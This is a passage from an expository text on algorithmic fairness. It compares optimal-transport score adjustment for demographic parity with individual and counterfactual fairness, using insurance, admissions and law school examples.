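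"We're all equal" is a statement about groups. It doesn't imply that any two individuals are equal, or that the data rank people correctly within their group. It supports parity, but matching by rank also requires assuming that the distortion preserved people's order within each group.

Zehlike and colleagues use the assumptions to decide how far to adjust the scores. Under "what you see is what you get", they leave the raw scores alone. Under "we're all equal", they move every group fully to the barycenter. Their method also allows intermediate settings, and they advise aligning the groups more fully the stronger the reason to suspect bias in the training data, especially when no reliable measure of the truth is available. But if bias has left the raw scores with no meaningful information, they would discard the model rather than repair it.

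They also suggest, more tentatively, that parity deserves more weight when a decision shapes someone's future opportunities, as in college admissions, or affects a basic need such as housing or health insurance. Similar treatment of people with similar scores deserves more weight when a decision mainly rewards past performance. They compare the first kind of decision to scholarships and the second to awards. This separate argument for parity could apply even if the raw scores were accurate.

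Their college example shows how much depends on the assumption. Group A's scores run from 0 to 0.5 and group B's from 0.5 to 1. The groups are the same size, their score distributions have the same shape, and the college admits the top half of all applicants. On raw scores, it admits everyone in B and nobody in A. After full alignment, both groups' scores run from 0.25 to 0.75, and the college admits half of each group. The best applicant in A and the worst in B both started at about 0.5, but A's best now has 0.75 and B's worst has 0.25. If we're all equal, a raw score of 0.5 did mean excellence in A and failure in B. If the raw scores were accurate for both groups, the college has moved two equally qualified people to opposite ends of the new range.

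Full alignment also works against a disadvantaged group in settings where it scores above the barycenter. Zehlike and colleagues warn that the adjustment then removes part of the group's advantage, so they recommend checking how each group performed before choosing how far to align it.

### Motor premiums under three models

Charpentier, Hu and Ratz (2023) applied full alignment to French motor insurance records covering 7,973 men and 4,464 women. They used logistic regression, gradient boosting (which adds up many small decision trees) and a random forest to predict each driver's chance of making a claim. They then adjusted the predictions for sex and, separately, for age. The table compares transport under each model with simple scaling, which multiplies every prediction in a group by the same factor.

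| Driver and raw score | Scaling | Transport, logistic regression | Transport, gradient boosting | Transport, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 10% | 9.46% | 9.83% | 9.66% | 8.92% |
| Woman, 10% | 11.12% | 10.38% | 10.49% | 12.80% |
| Young driver, 10% | 7.42% | 7.89% | 8.69% | 5.17% |
| Young driver, 20% | 14.84% | 21.82% | 18.09% | 9.93% |
| Driver over 65, 20% | 18.85% | 19.78% | 23.79% | 12.54% |

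For a man and a woman who both have a predicted risk of 10% before adjustment, the same-score gap is 0.55 points under logistic regression and 3.88 points under the random forest. The formula explains this difference through the predicted risk of the man who has the same rank as the woman. Calculated back from the adjusted scores, that risk is about 10.6% under logistic regression and about 14.4% under the random forest. Which man counts as her equal therefore depends on the model, so an insurer that adopts the equal-rank principle also has to defend its choice of model.

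The results for age are even less stable. A young driver with a raw score of 20% pays slightly more after transport under logistic regression, although young drivers as a group pay less. Under the random forest, the same raw score falls by half. Few drivers have a predicted risk this high, so the estimates of their ranks may be rough.

Charpentier and colleagues object that scaling looks only at averages. They also value transport because it preserves what actuaries call balance, meaning that the average premium still equals the average expected loss. Scaling by the correct factors preserves balance too, but the table's scaling column uses incorrect ones, about 0.94 for men and 1.11 for women. These would put men at about 8.5% and women at about 9.1% on average, which reverses the gap in actual claim rates. The factors that the paper derives in its text would give 9.7% and 10.6% for the two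 drivers who start at 10%, close to the results of transport under logistic regression.

The study doesn't report how much accuracy is lost through the adjustment. The theorem suggests that the increase in squared error could be tiny. The difference between the average claim rates of men and women adds only about 0.00001, whereas predicting the overall rate for everyone gives an error of about 0.08. Differences in the shape of the distributions would increase the error further. But squared error is a poor measure of the effect on customers, because whether a given driver has an accident is mostly chance. Under the random forest, the woman's expected cost, and with it her premium, rises by 28%.

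### The choice in long-term care insurance

Premiums for long-term products can bind a customer for decades. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (Lim, Xu and Zhou, 2026) studies insurance that pays for care in old age, where the premium depends on the yearly chances of becoming disabled, recovering and dying. It estimates these chances from a US survey of people over 50, with race as the sensitive attribute, and compares three sets of prices.

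A model that used race produced a clear gap between White people and both Black people and those of other races. Removing race from the model narrowed the gap. Averaging the original model's estimates over race, weighted by each race's share of policyholders, narrowed it further, mainly between Black and White people. Lim and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the direct effects of the other features.

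This averaging gave the same result as transport in the salary example, where men and women had the same CVs. Here the racial groups differ in their other features, so the results differ. Averaging stops the insurer from charging for race, either directly or through features that stand in for it, but keeps the price differences between groups that those features explain in their own right. Transport would remove those differences too. Lim and colleagues warn that parity may lead to unintended cross-subsidies, in which some customers pay for the risks of others.

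They do outline a version that uses transport to adjust the features instead of the prices. It handles only numerical features, but 14 of the 19 variables in their study are categories such as marital status. It would also satisfy parity only among people who buy at the same age, because parity across all buyers would require altering their ages.

### If the raw scores were right

The main objection to full alignment is that it damages calibration, the match between predictions and average outcomes. In the two-group example, a member of B with a raw score of 60 receives an adjusted score of 70. If the raw score was right, members of B with that score have an average outcome of 60, so the new prediction is 10 points too high.

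The members of A who receive 70 started with 80, so their prediction is 10 points too low. Under parity, the same share of each group receives this score, so the average outcome of everyone who receives it is exactly 70. The same holds at every score, because the formula averages the groups' raw scores at each rank, weighted by group size. The adjusted scores would therefore pass a check that ignores group labels, but a check within each group would reveal errors in opposite directions. These errors can hurt the people whose scores rise. If the score measures the ability to repay a loan, members of B may receive loans they can't afford.

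In insurance, the objection is that premiums stop matching risks. In *Risk Adequacy and Anti-Discrimination in Insurance Pricing*, Hansen, Weber and Wüthrich (2026) give each type of policyholder a benchmark price based on that type's expected claims, and sort policyholders into classes that each pay a single premium. They show that there is a limit to how similar the classes can be in their mix of protected groups while everyone still pays their benchmark price. Any stricter requirement must move some premiums away from the benchmark. Parity is the strictest, since it requires the same mix of groups at every premium. It can leave all premiums at the benchmark only if the groups' benchmark prices already have the same distribution.

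An insurer may also lose the customers it overcharges. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) notes that parity disregards real differences in risk, which often makes the insurer less competitive. Ireland's private health insurers charge everyone on a plan the same premium, whatever their health, but they operate under a scheme that evens out risks between companies. According to the paper, fairness across the market can suffer if that scheme is weak.

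Some actuaries therefore try to make pricing fairer by improving calibration. In *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026), a correction that made premiums match average claims at each premium level reduced prediction error on test data by 6.7%. Requiring this match for vehicles of different ages as well increased the reduction to 7.0%. Imposing parity, by contrast, increases prediction error if the raw scores are the best available predictions.

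Defenders reply that calibration compares predictions with recorded outcomes, which may carry the same bias as the predictions. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* gives the example of a model that predicts reoffending but is trained on arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, the model can match the arrest records perfectly and still overstate that group's reoffending. The salary model has the same fault, since it is calibrated to salaries in a biased market.

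An outcome measured independently of the suspected bias could show which view is right. A researcher could compare the outcomes of B members with a raw score of 60 to those of A members who scored 60 and A members who scored 80. If the B members do as well as the A members who scored 60, the raw scores were right and the adjustment introduced an error. If they do as well as those who scored 80, rank was the better guide. Equal average outcomes in the two groups would not be enough to settle the question, since the raw scores might still have ranked people wrongly within each group.

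Such measures are hard to find, because the true characteristic is usually impossible to observe. For reoffending, researchers could use surveys that ask people about crimes the police never recorded. For salaries, they could measure output directly in jobs that allow it, or send employers identical applications under men's and women's names. Supervisors' ratings would be less useful, since supervisors may share the bias that set the salaries.

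The defenders' reply is weaker in motor insurance. A claim is a cost that the insurer pays, and Charpentier and colleagues offer no evidence that the claims records are inaccurate for men or women. If the records are accurate, the case for equal premiums needs another basis, such as the EU's legal requirement of gender-neutral premiums or the belief that people shouldn't pay more for a characteristic they did not choose.

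A gap can also be both accurate and unjust, for example if one group had worse schools and really did learn less. Better measurement would confirm such a gap but not settle what to do about it. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) gives two counterexamples to the natural rule that predictions should satisfy parity exactly when the differences between groups are unjust, so agreeing that a gap is unjust would not by itself settle whether predictions should remove it.

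## The case for treating equal scores alike

An organisation that adjusts scores by rank will sometimes reject one person and accept another whose raw score was lower. In the two-group example, with a cut-off of 60 on adjusted scores, it rejects a member of A with a raw score of 65 and accepts a member of B with a raw score of 54. Critics of rank matching hold that two people with the same qualifications, or the same raw score, should get the same result whatever their group.

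Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, liken the view that equal scores should be treated alike to colour-blind arguments about race. Someone who must clear a higher bar than a member of another group to get the same loan may feel that they were harmed purely because of their skin colour. The view also makes complaints easy to prove. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, argue that any breach of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. Two files with the same raw score and different results are enough to prove a breach. A complaint that people with equal ranks within their groups were treated unequally would need the scores of everyone in both groups.

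The calibration objection supports the view too, since people who share an accurate raw score have the same expected outcome.

### How similar treatment limits the gap between groups

Dwork and colleagues require that the results for two people differ by no more than the distance between them. They also worked out how far a rule that meets this condition can depart from parity. For a yes/no decision, let $p(i)$ be person $i$'s chance of a yes, so the condition is $|p(i)-p(j)| \le d(i,j)$. Now pair the members of group $S$ with members of group $T$ in any way. Within each pair, the chances differ by at most the distance between the two people, so the groups' acceptance rates differ by at most the average distance within pairs. This holds for every pairing, including the one with the smallest average distance. Therefore

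$$\left|P(\text{yes} \mid S) - P(\text{yes} \mid T)\right| \le \min E[d(i,j)],$$

where the minimum runs over all pairings. The right-hand side is a transport distance between the groups, with $d$ itself as the cost instead of a squared difference. If no two people are more than 1 apart, the bound is exact: some rule that meets the condition has a gap of this size.

In the two-group example, suppose that two people's chances of acceptance can differ by at most one percentage point for each point between their raw scores. The transport distance between A and B is about 10.1 points, so the groups' acceptance rates can differ by at most about 10.1 percentage points. A lottery that gives someone with a raw score of $y$ a $y$% chance of acceptance comes close to this limit, since it accepts 60% of A and 50% of B. Accepting everyone with a raw score above 60 produces a gap of 48 percentage points,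 but this rule breaks the condition even within one group, because people scoring 59.9 and 60.1 get opposite results.

When two groups are close on the measure that defines similarity, treating similar people alike also brings the groups close to parity. The two requirements conflict only when the groups differ on that measure.

### Parity met in bad faith

Dwork and colleagues give several examples of unfair treatment under parity. A firm that wants an excuse to stop serving a group can deliberately select unqualified members of that group and later point to their poor results. In a milder version, auditors check how many minority candidates a firm interviews, and the firm takes little care to invite the strongest.

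A firm can also choose badly out of ignorance. Suppose the most talented members of a minority go into engineering, while the most talented members of the majority go into finance. A recruiter who ignores group membership and looks for economics graduates in both groups will therefore miss the minority's best candidates.

In another of their examples, an advertiser shows a product to equal shares of two groups but picks minority members who are likely to want it and majority members who are unlikely to. Parity holds for who sees the advertisement, but a click suggests that the person belongs to the minority.

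These examples are stronger objections to parity alone than to optimal transport. Xu and Strohmer point out that a firm that must also minimise error cannot select carelessly from any group. Transport preserves the ranking within each group, so the members with the highest raw scores still rank highest. Xu and Strohmer claim only a partial remedy for careless selection and lost accuracy, and they do not extend the claim to the advertiser's trick, which exploits differences within each group.

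### A condition kept within groups

Dwork and colleagues did not treat their condition as an argument against parity in every case. They considered a minority that makes up 10% of the population and a measure, such as creditworthiness, that sorts everyone into a low cluster and a high cluster. The low cluster contains 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the chances that a person in the low and high clusters sees an advertisement for a loan on good terms. People in the same cluster are close together, so each cluster has roughly one such chance. Parity then requires

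$$0.9p_0 + 0.1p_1 = 0.1p_0 + 0.9p_1,$$

which is true only if $p_0 = p_1$. Everyone must have the same chance of seeing the good offer, whatever their creditworthiness.

Dropping parity can also cause harm, because a lender hostile to the minority could then show the low cluster an offensive message instead of an ordinary offer. This would drive away 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority, even though the lender would be treating similar people identically.

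For such cases, Dwork and colleagues propose what they call "fair affirmative action". They keep parity and apply the similarity condition only within each group. The procedure has three steps:

1. Match each minority member to one or more majority members who will stand in for them. The stand-ins must cover the majority evenly, similar minority members must have similar stand-ins, and the average distance between people and their stand-ins should be as small as possible.
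2. Choose a rule for the majority that meets the similarity condition, counting the decision-maker's losses on both groups.
3. Give each minority member the average treatment of their stand-ins.

The result satisfies parity to within a chosen tolerance. The outcomes of two people in different groups can now differ by more than the distance between those people. Averaged over minority members, the largest such excess is at most the average distance between minority members and their stand-ins.

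This procedure is an early relative of the barycenter method, but it moves one group onto the other instead of moving both to a common middle. The barycenter method can also meet a within-group condition. In the two-group example, the adjustment multiplies differences between members of A by 0.75 and differences between members of B by 1.5, so the condition holds within each group with $K = 1.5$.

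In the paper that introduced individual fairness, Dwork and colleagues relax the condition between groups partly because distances may be less reliable across groups than within them. They also describe an alternative, a version of rank matching, which changes the measure so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. They attribute this idea to a philosophy of affirmative action according to which some people have undeveloped potential that their scores don't show.

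### Why no optimal adjustment treats equal scores alike

Xu and Strohmer consider requiring the condition to hold between groups too, with similarity measured by raw scores. They conclude that the only optimal trade-off between accuracy and parity that satisfies it is to leave the scores unchanged.

Equal raw scores are at distance zero, so the condition rules out any gap between people with the same score, however large the constant $K$. A single increasing map must then send both groups to the same distribution. Applying the map's inverse to that common distribution recovers each group's original distribution, so the two groups must have had the same distribution to begin with.

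In the two-group example, the maps are $10 + 0.75y$ for A and $-20 + 1.5y$ for B. They agree only at $y = 40$. Elsewhere, the same-score gap is

$$|0.75y - 30|,$$

which reaches 22.5 at a raw score of 70, where the member of A gets 62.5 and the member of B gets 85. Partial adjustment moves everyone a fraction $t$ of the way from their raw score to their fully adjusted score. The gap is then $t$ times as large, and it is zero at every score only if $t$ is zero.

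Adding random noise does not satisfy the condition. If the noise averages zero, the two people who scored 70 still receive 62.5 and 85 on average. If the noise has the same distribution for both, their results still follow different distributions.

The theorem assumes that the adjustment can handle any raw score in either group, which matters if the groups' actual scores don't overlap. Suppose one group's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 and an equally large group's from 0.6 to 1. Transport moves both groups to the range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the condition holds with $K = 2$ for the people in these groups. Nobody has the same raw score as anyone in the other group, so no two people with equal raw scores receive different adjusted scores. Xu and Strohmer reasonably reply that a usable rule must also score people who have not applied yet.

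The theorem covers only optimal rules, because a rule that gives everyone the same number satisfies both requirements. In the two-group example, if a rule treats equal raw scores alike and never gives a higher scorer less, each adjusted score corresponds to a cut-off on the raw scores. Parity requires the same share of each group to fall below that cut-off, which happens only at 40, where 2.3% of each group is below. The rule can therefore take at most two values, with a jump at 40, and since the similarity condition forbids jumps, it must be constant. Someone who wants both full parity and equal treatment of equal raw scores in this example would have to ignore the scores or sometimes rank a lower scorer above a higher one.

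### Allowing a limited difference

The looser condition in Xu and Strohmer's paper says that people whose raw scores lie within $\epsilon$ of each other must end up within $\delta$. Full adjustment is sure to meet this if it moves nobody by more than

$$L \le \frac{\delta - \epsilon}{2}.$$

Two people who start at most $\epsilon$ apart and each move by at most $L$ end up at most $\epsilon + 2L$ apart. If two equally large groups have the same spread and means 10 points apart, everyone moves by 5 points, so the two people end up at most $\epsilon + 10$ apart. A member of the lower-scoring group who starts $\epsilon$ ahead of a member of the other group finishes exactly $\epsilon + 10$ ahead, so this bound can't be improved.

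When the groups' scores have different spreads, the guarantee is looser. In the two-group example, a member of B with a raw score of 80 moves up by 20 points. If all scores lie between 30 and 80, this is the largest move, so the guarantee allows a gap of up to 40 points between people with the same raw score, though the largest actual gap is 30.

Xu and Strohmer applied the condition to real data. One dataset covers 20,454 law students, grouped as white or non-white, with grades as the outcome. Another covers 1,994 US communities, grouped by whether more than 30% of residents are African American. For the communities, they predicted the crime rate and, in a separate test, 11 outcomes together, including rents and home values. They used linear regression and a small neural network, and approximated the transport maps with straight lines.

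| Prediction and model | Typical change in score | Upper bound on the largest change ($L$) | $\delta - \epsilon$ that guarantees full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law grades, linear regression | 0.07 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Law grades, neural network | 0.08 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Crime rate, linear regression | 0.15 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Crime rate, neural network | 0.15 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Eleven outcomes, linear regression | 0.28 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
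| Eleven outcomes, neural network | 0.28 | 5.8 | 11.5 |

The typical change is the root mean square across people or communities. The bound on the largest change is far higher because it combines the largest shift in any group's mean with the largest stretch, applied to the largest score in the sample.

For each model, Xu and Strohmer set $\delta - \epsilon$ to 30%, 60% and 90% of the value in the last column, and found that the condition was guaranteed to hold over 30%, 60% and 90% of the path from the raw scores to full parity, respectively. These percentages follow from the formula and would be the same for any dataset. The guarantees are too weak to be very useful. Crime rates in the standard version of the communities data run from 0 to 1, so a permitted difference of 2.1 is more than twice the range. Even 30% of the way to parity, the guarantee allows two communities with the same raw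 prediction to end up 0.63 apart. Xu and Strohmer did not measure how large the same-score gaps actually were.

### Feature repair on census data

A more direct test is to check whether people with similar features still receive the same prediction after an adjustment. Zhou (2022), in *Group vs. Individual Algorithmic Fairness*, did this on the Adult dataset, a US census extract used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Zhou removed the group label, kept five numerical features such as age, education and weekly working hours, and repaired them by within-group rank using the method of Feldman and colleagues. The repair level ranged from 0, which leaves the features unchanged, to 1, which fully aligns them across groups. At each level, Zhou trained a logistic regression and compared each person's yes/no prediction with the average prediction for their nearest neighbours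 on the non-sensitive features. This measure, called consistency, is 1 when neighbours always get the same prediction.

With sex as the group label, the gap in acceptance rates closed at a repair level of about 0.6, and consistency declined gradually as repair increased to that level. With race, consistency also declined as the gap narrowed, but the changes were less smooth.

Zhou used simulated data to find out when the loss is largest. Each dataset had 20,000 people and a controlled Wasserstein distance between the groups' features. Full repair tended to reduce consistency when the groups were far apart, but the effect also depended on how their features differed. In one set of simulations at a distance of 0.2, repair lowered consistency from 0.98 to 0.94 when the groups differed in the mean of a feature, but raised it from 0.953 to 0.963 when they differed in its spread. When Zhou varied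 the means of two features together across 1,000 datasets, consistency began to fall only at distances between about 0.23 and 0.27. For comparison, the distance in the Adult data was 0.22 between the sexes and 0.11 between white and non-white people.

The transport formula suggests one reason for the contrast. If two groups differ only in their means, the same-score gap is constant across scores. If they differ only in spread, the gap is zero at the shared mean and grows towards the extremes, so a cut-off near the middle would produce few reversals.

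However, perfect consistency does not guarantee fairness. *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a college admissions system that recommends rejecting every applicant. The system treats similar people similarly, but applicants who could have succeeded at college still have a legitimate complaint.

### Similar by which measure?

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a common division of fairness standards into individual and group families. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real conflict is between beliefs about why groups differ. Suppose a college concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by 100 points. Under an individual standard, it can then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other, which favours the disadvantaged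 group much as parity does. If the college instead attributes the gap to personal choices, it can compare raw scores under an individual standard or use equal calibration, a group standard that permits the gap.

On this account, a rejected applicant with a higher raw score has grounds for complaint only if they dispute the college's explanation of the gap. In *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, Eva also links individual and group fairness by showing that Dwork and colleagues' condition is closely related to base rate tracking, a group criterion under which groups' average scores should differ only as far as their actual rates do.

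Fleisher argues that individual fairness cannot define fairness. Choosing a similarity measure requires prior moral judgments about which differences matter. Developers can try to learn the measure from people's judgments, but they risk copying implicit biases. Fleisher adds that, for many tasks, the relevant values are too different in kind to combine on one scale. Fleisher would still keep individual fairness as one tool among several.

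These replies show that raw scores are not a neutral standard, because comparing them across groups assumes that they are accurate. The principle that people deserve to be judged as individuals doesn't rescue raw scores, because, as Binns points out, a model gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so its scores are generalisations too. But comparing ranks is no more neutral, since it assumes that the scores are distorted.

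Agreeing on an adjusted measure does not necessarily end the conflict with parity either. In the two-group example, suppose everyone accepts that members of B deserve 10 extra points. The groups then have the same average, but A's scores are still more spread out, so 15.9% of A and 2.3% of B score above 70. Transport would still give different scores to people who are equal on this measure. A member of A with a raw score of 70 and a member of B with a raw score of 60 both have 70 after the bonus, but their fully adjusted scores are 62.5 and 70.

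Xu and Strohmer's argument applies to the corrected scores as well as the raw ones. The conflict disappears only if the correction gives both groups the same distribution, because people with equal corrected scores then also have equal ranks within their groups. Someone who thinks that bias explains six points of the ten-point gap between the averages, and that the other four are real, will still conclude that full parity treats similar people differently. Binns's reply therefore makes much of the dispute an empirical question about how distorted the scores are at each level and in each group.

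In Binns's lending example, a bank finds that women have worse repayment records than men, partly because clerks have been more lenient with men's deadlines and partly because women are more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The leniency makes men's records look better than they should. Someone who believes in treating equal risks alike can accept a correction for the leniency, because the corrected records predict risk better.

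The unpredictable expenses, by contrast, may actually make repayment less likely. Binns would also let the bank adjust for them if it judges their cause unjust. A man and a woman with the same true risk would then count as dissimilar, and the man could object even though he accepts every fact about the records. Binns concedes that men may still complain of losing loans to "less qualified" women under an adjusted individual standard, and that decision-makers will struggle to agree on which disadvantages to correct.

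## The case for comparing a person with themselves in the other group

On the causal view, a woman's prediction is fair if she would have received the same one had she been a man, with whatever record she would then have had. Neither equal rank nor equal score is enough to determine this.

This view can disagree with rank matching when group membership affects people unequally. Suppose two women apply to a university. One faced few barriers, scored 54, and would have scored 56 as a man. The other faced many, scored 50, and would have scored 60 as a man. Optimal transport preserves the order within each group, so it keeps the woman who scored 54 ahead, whereas the causal view puts the woman who scored 50 ahead. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a university can satisfy demographic parity even if the only women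 it admits are those who faced fewer barriers.

Checking the average effect of the group label would not be enough either. Kusner and colleagues point out that a rule could strongly favour half the population because of the label and strongly penalise the other half, and the average effect would still be zero.

### The test on law school students

Kusner and colleagues applied their test to a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. The task was to predict a student's first-year average from their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. The sensitive attributes were race and sex, which the researchers assumed affect all three results. They also assumed a hidden trait, knowledge, which they wrote as $K$:

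$$K \sim N(0,1), \qquad \text{GPA} \sim N(b_1 + w_1K + r_1,\ \sigma^2),$$

$$\text{LSAT} \sim \text{Poisson}\big(e^{\,b_2 + w_2K + r_2}\big), \qquad \text{first-year average} \sim N(w_3K + r_3,\ 1).$$

Each $r$ is the combined effect of the student's race and sex on that result. The Poisson distribution is a standard model for counts. For one student, the test has three steps.

1. Infer the likely values of $K$ from the student's GPA, LSAT score, race and sex. If scores in the student's group run lower at equal knowledge, a given LSAT score points to more knowledge.
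2. Change the student's race, keep the inferred values of $K$, and recompute the GPA and LSAT score.
3. Predict the first-year average from the new record and compare it with the original prediction.

Kusner and colleagues tested two ordinary models on simulated students, first with their recorded race and sex and then with altered ones. When race changed, the predictions of a model that used every feature shifted. The predictions of a model without race and sex shifted less, but they still shifted because the model used GPA and LSAT scores. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because the fitted effects of sex on these scores were small.

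The simplest way to pass the test is to predict only from things that the group label does not influence. No recorded feature met that condition here, so the researchers tried two substitutes. The first was the inferred value of $K$. The second was the part of each student's GPA and LSAT score left after subtracting what race and sex alone would predict. Under the second substitute, if one group averages 5 points lower on the LSAT, a 33 in that group is treated like a 38 in the other.

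The typical error (root mean squared error) was 0.873 for the model with every feature, 0.894 for the model without race and sex, 0.929 for predictions from $K$, and 0.918 for predictions from the leftover parts. In this dataset, counterfactual fairness made the typical error 5 to 6% larger than that of the model with every feature.

Both substitutes rest on the strong assumption that "we're all equal" in a hidden trait. The model gives $K$ the same distribution in every group, and the subtraction removes the whole average gap as if the label caused it. The experiment could not test this assumption, because the simulated students came from the same model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many causal models fit the same data, and that even experiments generally cannot refute counterfactual assumptions.

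A developer can also keep the features that the label influences. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a method that predicts once from a person's actual record and once from the record they would have had in the other group, then averages the two predictions, weighting each by the probability of its group label. If the causal model determines the other record exactly, the person and their counterfactual self have the same pair of records, so they get the same average. This differs from averaging over a label flip, which leaves the rest of the record unchanged.

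### Is this parity under another name?

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that the causal apparatus adds little. Their case has two halves.

They first show that counterfactual fairness implies parity. In the causal models they consider, background traits have the same distribution in every group, so a prediction computed from those traits alone does too. Their proof extends this to any counterfactually fair prediction.

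For the converse, they start from any predictor that satisfies parity, such as a transport-adjusted score. They define the person's background trait as the predictor's output, and then predict that trait. Changing the group label doesn't change the trait, so the prediction stays the same. They call this a trivial modification and conclude that the two criteria are basically equivalent.

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) rejects the converse. Silva, a co-author of the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that calling a number a background trait does not make it a cause of anyone's GPA.

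Suppose everyone has two potential scores, one for each group, and only the score for their actual group is ever on record. Both potential scores follow normal distributions, and their correlation across people is $\rho$. The prediction is the number of standard deviations by which a person's recorded score exceeds their own group's mean, so it satisfies parity. For someone with a prediction of 2, the prediction in the other group would have been normal with

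$$\text{mean } 2\rho, \qquad \text{standard deviation } \sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

If $\rho = 1$, the person's score in the other group would certainly have been 2, and the predictor is counterfactually fair. If $\rho = 0.5$, that score would have averaged 1, and the predictor fails. The recorded data look identical in both cases, and no experiment can reveal $\rho$, because nobody has a score in both groups.

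Silva accepts the first half of the argument for the simple case, in which the prediction depends only on background traits unrelated to the label. That half fails more generally, because the definition allows predictions based on causes of the label. Kusner and colleagues mention a mother's race, which is a cause of her child's race. A prediction based on the mother's race does not change when only the child's race is altered, but its distribution will differ between racial groups. Kusner and colleagues would normally add the mother's race to the list of sensitive attributes, but Silva stresses that this was advice and not part of the definition.

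Rosenblatt and Witter disagree with Silva less about the mathematics than their titles suggest. They recognise that parity need not imply counterfactual fairness once someone has specified a causal model, but their theorem lets the designer choose the model after seeing the predictor. Silva treats the model as a claim about how the records came about, and it has to come first. Silva's argument is stronger, because a criterion that a designer can meet by relabelling an output doesn't constrain anyone. But because $\rho$ can't be observed, a designer can choose a causal model in which a parity predictor passes, and a critic can choose one that fits the data equally well and in which it fails.

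Rosenblatt and Witter also compared methods on the law school data. Matching each student's within-group rank to the same rank in the whole population gave an error of 0.921, compared with 0.936 for predictions from inferred knowledge and 0.881 for an unconstrained linear model. In their plot of predictions for 40 Black men, rank matching kept the order of the unconstrained predictions, while the causal methods changed it heavily. They asked how methods that are fair under the same definitions could treat individuals so differently, and proposed that fair methods should preserve the order within each group.

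Silva replies that such instability is expected, because law school grades are hard to predict and even ordinary predictions order students quite differently from their actual grades. Keeping the original order is also not obviously desirable on the causal view, because if barriers held back some members of a group more than others, as with the two university applicants, that order is part of what needs correcting.

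### Parity among people of equal ability

In their work on counterfactually fair regression, Generali Lince and colleagues first specify a causal model and then ask which form of parity it implies. In their model, each person has an ability $V$, which has the same distribution in every group. Ability, the group label and chance events produce the person's features, and the features produce the outcome. They also assume that a known function $\psi$ recovers ability from the features $x$ and group label $s$, so $v = \psi(x,s)$.

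Under these assumptions, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to conditional demographic parity, which requires parity separately among people who share a trait, in this case ability. A student's counterfactual self has the same ability $v$, the new label $s'$ and redrawn chance events. The counterfactual features, and therefore the predictions, have the same distribution as those of actual students in group $s'$ with ability $v$. So changing the label leaves the distribution of the student's prediction unchanged exactly when predictions at ability $v$ have the same distribution in both groups.

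The transport formula then applies at each level of ability. Let $F_{v,s}$ and $Q_{v,s}$ be the distribution and quantile functions of the raw scores of people in group $s$ with ability $v$. The most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is

$$g(x,s) = \sum_{s'} p_{s'}\, Q_{v,s'}\big(F_{v,s}(f(x,s))\big), \qquad v = \psi(x,s).$$

This formula differs from the one for overall parity only in that all ranks and scores come from people of the same ability. Because ability has the same distribution in every group, parity at each level of ability implies overall parity, which agrees with the first half of Rosenblatt and Witter's argument. However, overall parity does not imply parity at each level.

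### A feature that reverses between groups

Generali Lince and colleagues show the difference with synthetic data. The data has two groups of equal size, with ability spread evenly from 0 to 1. A recorded feature rises with ability in group 1 and falls with it in group 0, and the outcome nearly equals the feature.

Without chance events, the raw score is $V$ in group 1 and $-V$ in group 0. Someone in group 1 with ability $V = 0.9$ has a raw score of 0.9 and a rank of 0.9. The score at that rank in group 0 is −0.1, so transport over the whole groups gives an adjusted score of 0.4. Someone in group 0 with the same ability has a raw score of −0.9 and a rank of 0.1. The score at that rank in group 1 is 0.1, so the adjusted score is −0.4. Adjusted scores in both groups are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, so parity holds exactly. But a person with ability 0.9 would lose 0.8 points by moving from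 group 1 to group 0. Only a person with ability 0.5 would get the same adjusted score in both groups.

Conditioning on ability compares 0.9 with −0.9 and gives both people a prediction of 0. It does the same at every other ability, so without chance events everyone receives the same prediction.

The actual test added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to the feature, which also affected the outcome. A person in group 1 with ability 0.9 and a random part of 0.3 has a raw score of 1.2. Conditioning on ability removes the 0.9 and keeps the 0.3. The table gives the results. The counterfactual gap is the average squared Wasserstein distance between the groups' predictions and their barycenter, computed among people of equal ability. The parity gap is the same distance computed over everyone in each group.

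| Method | Typical error | Counterfactual gap | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.0058 | 0.3303 | 0.2433 |
| Prediction from ability alone | 0.6416 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| Transport over whole groups | 0.4946 | 0.0833 | 0.0001 |
| Transport at equal ability | 0.5853 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |

These figures follow almost entirely from the design. Transport over whole groups moves everyone by 0.5, while transport at equal ability moves each person by their own $V$, which has a root mean square of 0.577. Predicting from ability alone also discards the random part of the feature, which was useful and unrelated to group membership. Whole-group transport removes only three-quarters of the counterfactual gap, however much data is available.

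The two forms of transport differ because of the reversal. In another synthetic test with three, five or ten groups, the label only shifted the feature up or down by a fixed amount, and the two forms produced nearly the same errors and counterfactual gaps. Whole-group transport can therefore be counterfactually fair, depending on how the label affects people at each level of ability.

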